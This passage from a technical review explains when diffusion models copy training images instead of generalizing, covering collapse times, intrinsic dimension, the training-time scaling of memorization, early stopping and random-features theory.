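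Biroli's team tested the theory on real pictures with U-Nets trained on 2,000 ImageNet images, at 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 pixels, and on 200 images from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs. One test reused their two-clone method, checking whether both clones ended on the same training image. The other recorded the last time at which the nearest training image changed. The two estimates agreed with each other and with the entropy criterion. The training sets had to be this small because, with more images, the networks could not represent the steep empirical score at low noise. The experiments therefore confirm the theory for networks that do memorize, and the networks' inability to represent the score at larger n is a clue to why other networks generalize.

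### Images near a low-dimensional surface

Gaussian noise in 1,024 dimensions is a poor model of photographs, because almost no random arrangement of pixels looks like one. The manifold hypothesis is that natural images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. The dimension of this surface is the intrinsic dimension, D.

The volume argument carries over easily. Perpendicular to the surface the clean data have no variance, so the noised data are exactly as wide as one of the balls, and these directions cancel from the comparison. Only the D directions along the surface remain:

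t_C = ½ log(1 + σ²/(n^(2/D) − 1)),

where σ² is now the variance along each of those D directions. Achilli, Ambrogioni and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Diffusion under the Manifold Hypothesis*, derived the equivalent result for a forward process that adds noise without shrinking the data. Achilli (2026), in *Statistical Physics of Generative Diffusion*, gives it in the form above and notes that George, Veiga and Macris also found it. For curved surfaces the 2025 team solved the equations numerically and found the same kind of scaling. The amount of data needed is therefore exponential in D instead of d.

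How much this helps depends on the variance σ². If each pixel keeps a variance of 1, as before, all of the image's variance has to fit into D directions, and σ² becomes d/D. For the same 32 × 32 images the formula then gives:

| Intrinsic dimension D | t_C with 32,768 images | Images needed for t_C = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.95 | 10^872 |
| 100 | 1.91 | 10^135 |
| 20 | 1.68 | 10^34 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 3 × 10^18 |

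With 32,768 images, reducing the dimension tenfold to 100 hardly changes the point at which collapse occurs. Each remaining direction carries ten times the variance, so it stays detectable at higher noise levels. When D is much larger than log n, which is about 10 here, D drops out of the formula. Low intrinsic dimension reduces the data requirement enormously, but the requirement is realistic only if D is very small.

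Achilli, Ambrogioni and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking how many examples a sample needs to reach the surface before collapsing. The number grows as ε^(−D/2), where ε is a small tolerance for how far the score may deviate from pointing straight at the surface. With ε = 0.01, that is 10^D images.

They also found two other important times, one before the collapse and one after. At the earlier onset time, each training example acquires a small basin of attraction, which catches only trajectories that pass unusually close to it. The basins then grow until they catch typical trajectories at t_C. In one worked case, the onset comes at a noise variance of about 0.10 and the collapse at about 0.04. The second time, after the collapse, is when the noised training set is closest to the true distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much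 two distributions differ. They describe this as the best generalization and find it surprising that it falls inside the memorization phase. But a sample taken at that time is a training example with a little noise on it, so the model can produce nothing new even when the density is most accurate.

### How the score loses dimensions

The formulas above treat D as known, but it can be estimated from the score, as Ventura, Achilli and colleagues (2024) show in *Manifolds, Random Matrices and Spectral Gaps*. They examine the Jacobian of the score, much as Kadkhodaie's team did for the denoiser. The Jacobian's eigenvalues measure how strongly the score pushes a point back after a small displacement in each direction. The push is strong for displacements away from the surface and weak for those along it, so the number of near-zero eigenvalues gives the dimension of the surface.

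Suppose the data are Gaussian and lie on a flat surface. If the noise has variance v and the data have variance γ in some direction, the strength of the score's push in that direction, multiplied by v, is v/(v + γ). Let some directions along the surface have γ = 1 and others γ = 0.01, while the directions perpendicular to the surface have γ = 0. At v = 100, all the values are close to 1, so they barely distinguish the surface from the perpendicular directions. At v = 0.1, they are 0.09, 0.91 and 1, so only the high-variance directions are clearly different from the perpendicular ones. At v = 0.0001, they are 0.0001, 0.01 and 1, so all the directions along the surface are. As the noise falls, the sample spreads out along the surface, first in the high-variance directions, and at the end the score only pushes it onto the surface.

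Ventura's team saw the same progression in networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CelebA, though the gaps between groups of eigenvalues were less distinct than in the theory, especially for CIFAR-10. The MNIST network ended with about 100 near-zero eigenvalues. The team describes the changes as crossovers, not phase transitions.

Their theory assumes the true score. With the empirical score, the estimated dimension must eventually fall to zero, because near an isolated training example the score points back toward that example from every direction. Achilli, Ventura and colleagues (2024), in *Losing dimensions*, asked whether the dimensions disappear all at once. Their data lay on a flat 7-dimensional surface in 30 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in two directions and 0.3 in the other five, and they trained a network on 500 points. As the noise decreased, the estimated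 dimension went from 2 to 7 and then to 5. The network had found the whole surface and then lost its two widest directions, which it had found first. They call this geometric memorization: the model fixes some features of the training data while others can still vary. Their approximate theory also predicts that the score becomes sensitive to individual training examples sooner in directions with greater variance.

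The dimension also fell gradually on real images. The team estimated it at very low noise (t = 10^(−5)) for networks trained on subsets of five image collections. It was stable for training sets of around 10,000 images, declined smoothly between 10,000 and 1,000, and approached zero below 1,000. For most collections, generated images in the intermediate range looked foggy. These estimates were all made at x = 0, which may not be typical of the points that samples visit. They do not contradict the sharp collapse that Biroli and colleagues derived, because that result concerns typical trajectories in infinite dimension, while the Jacobian describes the score around one point.

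### Why real networks cannot have learned the empirical score

The networks in *Losing dimensions* had between 24 and 62 million parameters. Depending on the dataset, they began to shift from copying to generalizing at 2,000 to 4,000 images and finished at 16,000 to 32,000. By the formula, a perfectly trained model would need 10^135 images of 32 × 32 pixels to delay the collapse to t = 0.01, even with an intrinsic dimension of 100, about what Ventura's team measured for MNIST. Taken at face value, the formula implies that 32,768 images would be enough only if D were about 2, but it is unreliable for such a small D because its derivation assumes that D is large.

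A network that makes new images from tens of thousands of examples therefore cannot have learned the empirical score at low noise, though it could have learned it at high noise, above t_C, where the empirical and true scores agree. Hunt and colleagues draw the same conclusion from experiments in which models that used the exact empirical score failed to generalize on data of realistic dimension. Something in the network or its training must keep the learned score smoother than the optimum, and this smoothness reduces the amount of data needed. *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) gives one reason. The error in estimating a density on a k-dimensional surface from N examples shrinks only like N^(−1/k). A coarse score can learn the shape of the surface with an error that shrinks almost like 1/N, but it learns a somewhat different density.

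Biroli and colleagues warn that smoothing early in the reverse process, when a sample's class is determined, could also make the model produce realistic images in the wrong proportions, such as too many pandas and too few seashores. Even so, the savings in data can be very large. *Asymptotic Learning Curves for Diffusion Models with Random Features Score* (2026) traces how the theoretical data requirement fell from exponential in d, for the exact empirical score, to exponential in the intrinsic dimension, and then to linear in d when George and colleagues replaced the exact score with a random-features network.

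## How does training time affect copying?

A network learns the jagged part of the empirical score last, and this is the part that makes it copy training images. Stopping training early enough therefore keeps the learned score smooth. Early stopping helps only if the model generates good images before it starts copying. Bonnaire and colleagues measured both times in U-Nets trained on CelebA faces and found that only the time when copying starts depends on the size of the training set.

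### Good images first, copies later

The team cropped the faces to 32 × 32 pixels and trained on between 128 and 32,768 of them. They varied the network size from 0.26 to 16 million parameters by changing the width W, the number of channels at the finest resolution, from 8 to 64. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which moves the weights a small distance at each step to reduce the loss on a random batch of images and carries over part of the previous move. They avoided adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the steps during training, because these complicate the comparison of times. Each step used 512 images, or the whole set if it was smaller. Every run lasted at least 2 million steps, and the longest lasted 11 million. The team computed the FID and the share of copies at 40 points in each run.

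With W = 32 (4 million parameters), the FID reached its minimum after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of training images, n. The share of copies stayed at zero for longer and began to rise at a time proportional to n. Bonnaire's team plotted each curve against τ/n, where τ is the number of training steps, and divided it by its final height. The rescaled curves overlapped and rose at about τ/n = 300. For this network, τ_gen ≈ 100,000 steps and τ_mem ≈ 300n steps.

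Setting the two times equal gives n ≈ 330, the smallest training set for which early stopping can work. With fewer images, copies appear before the pictures are any good. With more, there is a safe window between the two times, and it widens in proportion to n:

| Training images | Copying begins (steps) | Multiple of τ_gen |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 38,000 | 0.4 |
| 330 | 100,000 | 1 |
| 1,024 | 310,000 | 3 |
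| 4,096 | 1.2 million | 12 |
| 32,768 | 9.8 million | 98 |

Doubling the network's width W halved both τ_gen and τ_mem, with τ_gen ≈ 3 million/W and τ_mem ≈ 9,600n/W for n training images. The width cancels when the two times are equal, which leaves n ≈ 310. This estimate is rough because copying sets in gradually, but it fits the team's finding that the critical size barely depends on the network for widths above 8. A wider network therefore does not need more images to have a safe window between the two times, but its training has to stop sooner.

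In one run, with 1,024 images and W = 32, the model produced no copies after 190,000 steps and had an FID of 35.1. After 1.62 million steps, 34.1% or 47.2% of the images it generated were copies (Bonnaire and colleagues give both figures). The FID had improved to 19.1, so choosing between these two checkpoints by FID would select the one that copies.

The gap between training and test loss opens before the first copies appear, so it gives some warning of copying. It also opens at a time proportional to n. The proportionality held with cut-offs of 1/2 and 1/4 in the distance-ratio test and with Adam, although with Adam both the gap and the first copies appeared after far fewer steps.

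### Seeing the same image many times

The delay may occur because a network starts to copy an image only after training on it enough times. With batches of 512, a network at τ/n = 300 has trained on each image about 150,000 times, however large the training set.

Bonnaire's team tested whether repetition determines when copying begins by using the whole training set at every step, for sets of 128 to 512 images. Each network saw every image once per step, so if repetition were the cause, copying would begin at the same step for every training set size n. Instead, the onset still grew in proportion to n. The network trained on 512 images took about four times as many passes through its images to begin copying as the network trained on 128.

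This control covers only small sets, for which the standard batch was already the whole set. In a second experiment, the team drew up to 4,096 points from two Gaussian clusters in 8 dimensions and trained a small fully connected network on all of them at every step. Because they knew the true distribution, they could measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the generated samples from it. The divergence fell nearly to zero at a time that did not depend on n. It then rose again, along with the share of copies, at a time proportional to n.

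This happens because each example contributes 1/n of the average loss. As the training set grows, the pull towards the steep detail around any one example weakens, and learning that detail takes proportionally more steps. With small batches, an example appears less often but counts for more when it does, so its average pull per step is the same. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart make this argument precise for kernel methods in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, and the same two times follow from the eigenvalues of the random-features model.

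The evidence on batch size is nevertheless mixed. Favero's team found that the onset came at essentially the same step with small batches and with the full set. Marion and Wu, who trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 16 to 128 images, found that doubling the batch halved the number of steps before the losses separated, so overfitting began after a fixed number of views per image, as the repetition account predicts. They used Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so the noisier gradients of small batches slow its steady progress. This may explain part of the disagreement, but they did not test it. Given the full-batch results, repetition cannot be the whole cause, but it may matter when batches are small.

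### Three regimes

Bonnaire's team summarizes the experiments in a diagram with the number of training images n on one axis and the number of parameters p on the other. A network of a given size passes through three regions of the diagram as n increases.

- **Memorization.** With fewer than about 300 images, the network copies before it can produce good pictures, so no stopping time gives good new images.
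- **Generalization by early stopping.** With more images, the network is still able to copy its training set and will do so eventually, but it first passes through a period in which it makes good new images. The team calls this dynamical regularization.
- **Generalization by limited capacity.** Beyond a threshold n*(p), which grows with the network, the network cannot represent the empirical score and does not copy however long it trains. The team calls this architectural regularization.

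If training stops at τ_gen, the border of the copying region lies at about the same training set size n for all but the smallest networks. Training for three or eight times as many steps moves the border to larger n. For small networks it soon stops moving, because they run out of capacity, but for larger ones it keeps moving.

The best evidence for the third region is the longest run. With 32,768 images and W = 32, the test loss was still close to the training loss after 11 million steps, or 336 steps per image. Smaller sets had already produced copies by that number of steps per image. The position of n*(p) is less certain. The team estimated it from runs of 2 million steps and reports that the border had stopped moving by then. But by the rule τ_mem ≈ 9,600n/W, a network with W = 32 starts to copy within 2 million steps only if it has fewer than about 6,700 training images. An estimate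 of n* above that number would reflect the length of training as much as the capacity of the network.

Training time also affects how to interpret the thresholds from CIFAR-10, where Gu's team trained on every set for the same number of passes. At a fixed batch size, equal passes mean equal τ/n, so the timing rule predicts that copying begins at the same pass for every set. Yet copies were far rarer with 5,000 images than with 1,000. The rule predicts only when copying starts, not how fast it spreads. Marion and Wu found that copying spreads more slowly as the training set grows, even after they rescaled time by n. Bonnaire's team likewise had to divide each curve by its final height, which varied with n, before the curves matched.

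### Larger networks and other kinds of data

Bonnaire's team used networks that were small by current standards. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, which appeared at almost the same time, trained U-Nets with about half a billion parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. Even the largest of these sets contains only about 50 million pixel values, or one for every ten parameters. The training and validation losses fell together at first, then separated at a time proportional to the number of images. After 262,144 steps, 1% of the generated images were copies for the largest set, and up to 100% were for the smaller sets. When training on the 16,384 images was stopped at the point where the losses separated, the model produced no copies and had an FID of 5.4.

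The proportionality also lets an engineer measure the onset on small sets and extrapolate to larger ones. Favero's team fitted a power law to sets of at most 2,048 images and predicted the onset for 16,384 images to within 12%.

The same pattern appeared in a text model and a fine-tuned image model. The text model, a 165-million-parameter transformer that generates text by filling in masked characters, trained on 64 to 1,024 Wikipedia passages. After long training, it reproduced them with only a few wrong letters. The image model was Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned on up to 8,192 captioned pictures. After 8,192 steps, its images were about as varied as the dataset, but by the end of training their similarity to the nearest training image had doubled.

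Stopping training early prevents copying, but it does not make up for too little data. One experiment used diffusion models trained on strings from an artificial grammar, in which each symbol expands into shorter-range symbols over several levels. For a grammar with three levels, a model needs about 4,096 strings to learn all the rules. With 16,384 strings, the model generated valid new strings before it began to copy. With 256, the only valid strings it generated were copies of its training data. In a grammar with five levels, 1,024 strings were about a tenth of what the model needed. It learned the short-range rules, but the errors at the two highest levels fell only once it was reproducing its training strings. Stopping early with too little data can therefore produce samples that are coherent over short ranges but make no sense as a whole.

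Marion and Wu report that it was hard to find a setting in which a model would first produce good images and later copy, within a reasonable amount of computing. A model trained on very few images copies quickly but never produces good new ones, while a standard model trained on a large dataset produces good images but does not reach the copying stage. They settled on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images and networks of 3 to 201 million parameters, though the quality of the new images from 2,048 examples was still limited. Larger training sets delayed overfitting and improved the best quality reached before it. Larger networks also improved the best quality but began to overfit sooner.

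They infer that most practical training runs end long before copying would start, and consider the question of why diffusion models do not memorize "largely resolved". The linear rule supports this inference for a typical image, but only when extrapolated far beyond the sizes at which it has been tested. It does not explain the rare copies that Carlini's team extracted from Stable Diffusion, for which duplicates in the training data are a likely cause.

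In Marion and Wu's runs, the distance between the generated and the real images fell, unexpectedly rose, and then fell again during training, whether they measured it by FID or by a related distance. While the distance was high, the models had a low training loss but generated a distribution far from the real one. Marion and Wu suspected that the network learns to remove heavy and light noise at different speeds, but separating the loss by noise level showed no clear pattern. They did not see the effect in similar experiments on ImageNet. They point out that it also appears in the 1,024-image run of Bonnaire's team, which would explain how the FID there could improve from 35.1 to 19.1 after it had supposedly settled. In the 16,384-image run of Favero's team, the FID rose after the onset of overfitting, which the team attributed to a loss of diversity through copying. But only 1% of that model's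 images were copies even at the end of training, so this may be the same unexplained rise.

### When to stop

The usual rule in machine learning is to stop training when the loss on held-out data is lowest. Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, applied this rule to U-Nets of up to 240 million parameters trained on 2,048 CelebA images. The lowest test loss fell steadily as the networks grew, and the large networks that stopped early beat every small network that trained to the end. The FID of the early-stopped networks, however, fell, rose and fell again as size increased. The team suspects that test loss is an imperfect guide to image quality and conjectures that stopping at the best FID would remove the rise. Doing so would be risky with small training sets, since the model with the best FID in the 1,024-image run was one that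 copies training images.

A more serious objection is that a model can depend on its particular training images before the test loss reaches its minimum. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) call this biased generalization in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*. Marc Mézard is an author of both this paper and the one that reported the CelebA timings, and the experiments use nearly the same code and images. The team used Adam to train 15 networks, each on a different set of 1,024 faces. They then generated 512 images from each network, using the same random noise for every network, and compared the outputs of every pair of networks.

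The images from different networks became more alike until about the 620th pass through the data, and then began to diverge. The test loss kept falling until about the 1,333rd pass. At that point, some pairs of networks generated visibly different faces from the same noise, and some of these faces had features of the nearest training image. The usual copy count did not reflect these changes and stayed below 0.1% throughout. The denoisers showed the same change. At first, two networks' outputs differed equally on noisy training images and noisy new images. After the turning point, they differed more on images that only one of the networks had trained on.

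The test loss misses this because of what it averages over. Garnier-Brun's team used a synthetic grammar, similar to the one that Favero's team used, for which an algorithm computes the exact best guess x̂ of the clean sequence x_0 from its noisy version. If the network's guess is x̂_θ, its loss splits into two terms:

loss = −x̂ · log x̂_θ − (x_0 − x̂) · log x̂_θ.

The first term measures how close the network is to the exact answer. The second averages to zero over new data but not over a finite training set, because x̂ is the average of x_0 given the noisy input over the whole data distribution. On the training set, the network can lower the second term by shifting its output towards the examples it has seen. Training lowers both terms for a while, but only the decrease in the first lowers the test loss.

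The grammar also let the team test for the effect in generation. They added noise to a sequence, had the model remove it, and counted how much of the original came back. At the turning point, the model recovered its training sequences no better than new ones. At the minimum of the test loss, it recovered training sequences noticeably better than new ones, although it had also improved on new ones. The team's explanation is that a network first learns coarse features, which are the same in any large enough sample. It then learns finer features that the data only partly determine, and fills in the rest from its training examples. Consistent with this, the biased phase was wider with 5,000 sequences than with 12,000 and almost disappeared with 70,000.

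Favero's team had also compared two networks trained on separate sets of 2,048 faces each, and reported nearly identical images until the training and test losses separated. The two findings are partly compatible, because the losses can separate while the test loss is still falling. Stopping at the separation may therefore avoid much of the bias that remains when training continues to the minimum test loss. Garnier-Brun's team also averaged over 105 pairs and saw large differences between runs, which a single pair could hide. Their objection therefore applies to the standard stopping rule, and stopping earlier would still help. Finding the right moment by their method requires a second network and a second set of images, and the network stopped there is somewhat less accurate on new data. They tested only small images and moderate datasets, and they do not propose a remedy.

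Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, acknowledge that early stopping "may be insufficient" and instead add a penalty on large weights. The penalty is strong enough to hold back only the part of the score that the network learns slowly and that is specific to individual examples. With 256 faces, the penalized network produced no copies over 10,000 steps, compared with about 50% without the penalty, and its test loss was no worse. This only partly answers Garnier-Brun's team, whose networks were already biased when almost none of their images counted as copies. Comparing penalized networks trained on separate datasets would show whether the penalty also removes the bias.

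## What is a random-features diffusion model?

The CelebA experiments measure when copying begins, but nobody can solve the training equations of a U-Net to derive that time. George and colleagues therefore replaced the U-Net with a network simple enough to solve exactly, and Bonnaire and colleagues used the same network to calculate the two training times. At one noise level, it estimates the score as

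s_A(x) = (A/√p) σ(Wx/√d).

W is a p × d matrix of independent draws from the standard normal distribution. Multiplying it by the noisy point x gives p random weighted sums of the coordinates of x. Applying a nonlinear function σ, usually the hyperbolic tangent, to each sum gives the p features, or activations. The d × p matrix A combines them into d outputs, one for each coordinate of the score. Training changes A but not W.

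The n training examples come from a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, so the true score is −x at every noise level. Each noise level has its own W and A, so each value of t can be analyzed separately. The dimension d, the number of examples n and the number of features p all go to infinity, while the ratios ψ_n = n/d and ψ_p = p/d stay fixed. The errors should then converge to values that do not depend on the random draw.

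Simulations can be fairly small. Bonnaire and colleagues used d = 100, p = 6,400 and between 400 and 3,200 examples. Here p is the number of features, while the number of trained weights is the number of entries in A, d × p = 640,000.

### Where random features come from

Random features began as a way to save computing time. A kernel method predicts the output at a new point from its similarity to every training point, as measured by a function called the kernel. Training on n points involves an n × n matrix of similarities, which becomes unwieldy when n is large. In 2007, Rahimi and Recht, in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, proposed drawing random directions, recording the cosine and sine of each point's projection on them, and fitting a linear regression to these features. The products of two points' features, averaged over the directions, approximate the kernel. On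 18,000 census records, this method took 36 seconds and gave an error of 5%, compared with 13 minutes and 9% for an exact support vector machine, a standard kernel method.

Random features approximate the kernel reliably when they greatly outnumber the examples. Liao, Couillet and Mahoney, in *A random matrix analysis of random Fourier features*, showed that the approximation breaks down when the number of examples, the dimension and the number of features grow at the same rate. Each entry of the n × n matrix still approaches its kernel value, but the small errors across all the entries add up. Random features therefore behave differently from a kernel method in the limit that the diffusion theory uses.

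In that limit, researchers had already used random features to explain double descent in regression, where test error falls as a model gains parameters, rises to a peak where the model first fits the training data exactly, and then falls again. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, derived the whole curve for a random-features model. The error peaks at p = n, where it diverges as the penalty on large weights goes to zero. Choosing the best penalty for each p removes this peak. The norm of the fitted weights also peaks near p = n. Liao and colleagues proved that the error peak occurs under very weak assumptions about the data and observed it on images of handwritten digits.

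Mei and Montanari also point out that a random-features model with far fewer than d² features can learn only the linear part of a function. The diffusion model can still learn the true score, because that score is −x, which is linear.

### Training is a linear equation

The output is linear in A, so the training loss is quadratic in A. Expanding the square leaves two averages over the training examples and all possible noise:

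U_ij = average of σ(w_i · x_t/√d) σ(w_j · x_t/√d),

V_ik = average of σ(w_i · x_t/√d) ξ_k,

where w_i is row i of W. The p × p matrix U is the expected activation matrix. Its diagonal entries are the mean squares of the features, and an off-diagonal entry is large when two features tend to be large together. The p × d matrix V measures how each feature varies with the noise in each coordinate, which is what the network has to predict. The loss per dimension is then

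L(A) = 1 + (Δ_t/dp) Tr(A U Aᵀ) + (2√Δ_t/(d√p)) Tr(A V).

With A = 0 the network predicts no noise and the loss is 1. Gradient descent with very small steps follows

dA/dτ = −(2Δ_t/ψ_p) A U − (2d√Δ_t/√p) Vᵀ,

where τ is the number of steps times the learning rate, divided by d².

This equation couples the p columns of A, but the eigenvectors of U separate them. Let u be a unit eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, so that Uu = λu. It defines a weighted combination of the features, and λ is the mean square of that combination over the noised training set. The vector a = Au/√p is the network's output per unit of that combination. Multiplying the equation by u/√p gives

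da/dτ = −(2Δ_t λ/ψ_p) a − (2√Δ_t/ψ_p) Vᵀu.

No other eigenvector appears. Starting from A = 0, the solution is

a(τ) = a_∞ (1 − e^(−τ/τ_λ)), with a_∞ = −Vᵀu/(λ√Δ_t) and τ_λ = ψ_p/(2Δ_t λ).

The time the network takes to learn each combination of features is inversely proportional to that combination's eigenvalue λ. With ψ_p = 64 and t = 0.1, a combination with λ = 1 takes τ ≈ 180, and one with λ = 0.01 takes τ ≈ 18,000. If the eigenvalues fall into well-separated groups, training proceeds in stages.

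Substituting the solution into the loss shows how much each combination contributes:

L(τ) = 1 − (1/d) Σ_k (‖Vᵀu_k‖²/λ_k)(1 − e^(−2τ/τ_k)),

where τ_k is the learning time of eigenvector u_k. A combination whose ‖Vᵀu_k‖² is zero never changes the training loss, however long the network trains. One with a small eigenvalue can lower the loss substantially, but only late in training.

### Gaussian equivalence

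U contains products of nonlinear functions of random sums, which are hard to handle directly. Gaussian equivalence replaces each feature σ(z) with a linear term plus independent Gaussian noise, where z = w_i · x_t/√d is close to a standard normal variable. The linear term is μ₁z, the best linear approximation to σ(z), with μ₁ = E[σ(z)z]. The noise has the same variance as the remainder σ(z) − μ₁z, which is μ*² = E[σ(z)²] − μ₁².

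For the hyperbolic tangent, μ₁ ≈ 0.61 and μ*² ≈ 0.027. At z = 1, for example, tanh(z) is about 0.76, of which the linear part contributes 0.61 and the remainder 0.16. The remainder accounts for about 7% of the feature's mean square, which is about 0.39. For the ReLU function, max(z, 0), μ₁ is 0.5 and the remainder's variance is about 0.091. For each function, μ₁ and μ*² are the same at every noise level because unit-variance data keep unit variance as noise is added.

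Mei and Montanari give an informal argument for treating the remainders as independent, even though each is an exact function of the same x. Two random rows of W are almost perpendicular in high dimension, so the sums z for two features have a correlation of only about 1/√d. The remainders no longer contain the linear part, so their correlation is of order 1/d or smaller. Mei and Montanari also proved that the test error in regression is the same for the true features and for their Gaussian replacements. The equivalence applies to overall quantities like test error, and the output for any particular x still differs.

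In the diffusion model, the remainder has two parts, because each training example appears with many different noise draws. One part, with variance v_t², depends on the training example and stays the same when the noise changes. The other, with variance s_t², changes with every draw. The two variances add up to μ*². Bonnaire and colleagues show that U then has the same spectrum as

(1/n) GGᵀ + Δ_t μ₁² WWᵀ/d + s_t² I, with G = e^(−t) μ₁ WX/√d + v_t Ω.

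The columns of X are the training examples, and Ω is a p × n matrix of independent standard normal variables. Column ν of Ω holds p random numbers that belong only to training example ν. For the hyperbolic tangent at t = 0.01, the fixed part makes up roughly nine tenths of the remainder's variance, so each example's remainder changes little from one noise draw to the next.

V simplifies to μ₁√Δ_t W/√d, which contains no training data. The training set therefore affects the training of this network only through U.

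The fingerprints let the network approximate the empirical score, which is [e^(−t) x_ν − x]/Δ_t close to training example x_ν at low noise. The linear parts of the features can produce −x/Δ_t, which is the same function of x everywhere. The term e^(−t) x_ν/Δ_t depends on the example, and A can produce it by adding that vector whenever the features match fingerprint ν. When features greatly outnumber examples, the fingerprints are almost perpendicular to one another, so A can do this for each example separately. Each fingerprint enters U with a weight of v_t²/n, so the learning time depends on the size of the training set.

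The remainders also add a small error to the true score. If A combines the linear parts into exactly −x, this error is random, with a standard deviation of about 0.27/√(ψ_p − 1) in each coordinate. With ψ_p = 64, that is about 0.03, compared with 1 for the score itself.

### Why a linear network is not enough

Removing σ leaves an even simpler model, the linear denoiser, whose output is a matrix times x plus a constant. Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias*, solve its training exactly. Under squared error, a linear denoiser depends on the data only through their mean and covariance, so any dataset is equivalent to a Gaussian with the same two. Fully trained on n examples, it learns the score of that Gaussian,

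s(x, t) = −(e^(−2t) Σ̂ + Δ_t I)^(−1) (x − e^(−t) μ̂),

where μ̂ and Σ̂ are the mean and covariance of the training set. For the training set {−1, +1}, the formula gives −x, which is far from the steep empirical score at low noise. No amount of training closes this gap, because a single matrix cannot pull different points toward different training examples.

The linear denoiser's samples are also Gaussian. If the training set has fewer images than pixels, each sample amounts to the average image plus a random combination of the training images' differences from that average. Merger and Goldt (2025), in *Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models*, found that linear models produced more varied samples than U-Nets and did not show the same kind of copying.

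Linear denoisers reproduce part of what real networks do. They first learn the directions in which the data vary most. Wang and Pehlevan found that the training time needed to generate the right variance along a direction is inversely proportional to that variance, so a direction with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long. In images, they learn coarse structure before fine detail. This inverse relationship held in U-Nets built from fully connected layers, but convolutional U-Nets learned many directions almost at once, which the researchers attribute to local convolution.

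Linear denoisers also overfit when n is smaller than d. The training examples do not vary in some directions, so the network treats any variation there as noise and does poorly on new data. The network also learns these directions most slowly, so Merger and Goldt found that early stopping helps, as does a penalty on large weights. Once n exceeds d, the gap between training and test loss becomes small. For Gaussian data, the Kullback–Leibler divergence per dimension is then about d/(4n) whatever the covariance, or 0.025 with ten examples per dimension.

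A linear denoiser therefore cannot explain how the CelebA U-Nets overfit training sets much larger than d. With random features, the number of fingerprints the network can distinguish depends on p, which can be far larger than d.

### What the model simplifies

George and colleagues list the frozen first layer, the separate network for each noise level and the unstructured data among the limitations of their analysis. They also study only the minimizer of the loss. Bonnaire and colleagues instead analyze gradient descent, assuming that A starts at zero and σ is odd. The table compares their solvable model with the U-Nets they trained on faces.

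| | CelebA U-Nets | Random-features model |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Grayscale faces of 1,024 pixels | Independent Gaussian coordinates |
| True score | Unknown | −x |
| Trained weights | All layers | Second layer only |
| Noise level | One network takes t as an input | A separate network for each t |
| Size | 1 to 16 million parameters in most runs | d, n and p infinite, with fixed ratios |
| Noise in the loss | Random draws at each step | Exact average over all noise |
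| Optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent with momentum | Gradient descent on the full training set with vanishing steps |
| Evidence of memorization | Loss gap and share of copies among 10,000 samples | Loss gap and distance from the true score |

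## Where is the boundary in a fully trained random-features model?

Each combination of features in a random-features network has a finite learning time, so a network that trains long enough reaches the minimum of its training loss. George and colleagues calculated how far the score at this minimum lies from the true score, as a function of the number of features p, the number of training examples n, and the number m of noise draws per example. The score passes gradually from generalizing to memorizing around p = n. Stopping training earlier moves the boundary by an amount that depends on the eigenvalues of the expected activation matrix U.

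### What the two theorems compute

The loss is quadratic in the trained weights A, so its minimum has a closed form. George and colleagues add a small penalty on large weights, of strength ε (usually 0.001), and obtain

A/√p = −Vᵀ(U + εI)^(−1) / √Δ_t.

The fully trained model is the end point of gradient descent, with ε added to every eigenvalue of U. Its training error is the average of ‖√Δ_t s_A(x_t) + ξ‖²/d over the noised training examples. Its test error is the average squared distance per coordinate between the learned score and the true score at new noised points. For standard Gaussian data the true score is −x, so a network that always outputs zero has an error of 1 on both measures. The test error also limits how far the model's samples can be from the true distribution. If the reverse process starts from the right distribution, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution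 and the model's samples is at most d/2 times the integral of the test error over t.

The first theorem covers m = ∞, where the loss averages over all possible noise, and the second covers m = 1. Both give the average errors in the limit of infinite d, n and p with fixed ratios. George and colleagues expect the errors of any single large network to be close to these averages, but they do not prove it.

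The proofs have two steps. Substituting the optimal A into the errors leaves traces of matrix products such as

K = (1/d) Tr[(Wᵀ/√d)(U + εI)^(−1)(W/√d)].

Gaussian equivalence first replaces U with a combination of purely Gaussian matrices. The inverse is still awkward, and the second step removes it with a linear pencil. This is a larger block matrix whose blocks are constants or single Gaussian matrices, arranged so that its inverse contains the product of interest. For example, (εI + GGᵀ)^(−1) is the top left block of the inverse of

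[ εI  G ]
[ −Gᵀ  I ].

In high dimension, the traces of the blocks of such an inverse satisfy a closed set of algebraic equations. The first theorem uses four equations in four unknowns, which George and colleagues solve numerically. Bonnaire's team had studied the same matrix U with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics, and the two methods lead to equivalent equations.

### The change around p = n

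A low training error does not by itself mean that the network has memorized, because some of the error does not depend on the network. With infinitely many noise draws, George and colleagues split it as

training error = F_t + Δ_t M_t.

The training error splits into F_t, the loss of the empirical score, and M_t, the mean squared distance between the learned and empirical scores at the noised training points. There is no cross term because the empirical score is the average noise given the noisy point, so the difference between the actual noise and this average is uncorrelated with any function of that point. F_t is the same for every network, so extra features can lower the training error only by moving the learned score towards the empirical one.

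The team computed both errors for n = 20d and the ReLU function. At large t, F_t is about e^(−2t), so the training error rises as t decreases, while the test error stays flat. At small t, the empirical score recovers the noise on a training example almost perfectly, and F_t is close to zero. The training error then depends only on how well the network approximates the empirical score. As p grows, the training error falls and the test error rises steeply.

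At diffusion time t = 0.01, with the number of training examples n fixed, the test error rises rapidly when the number of features p is around n. When p is much smaller than n, the test error is small and the training error is constant. When p is much larger than n, the test error is high and the training error is small.

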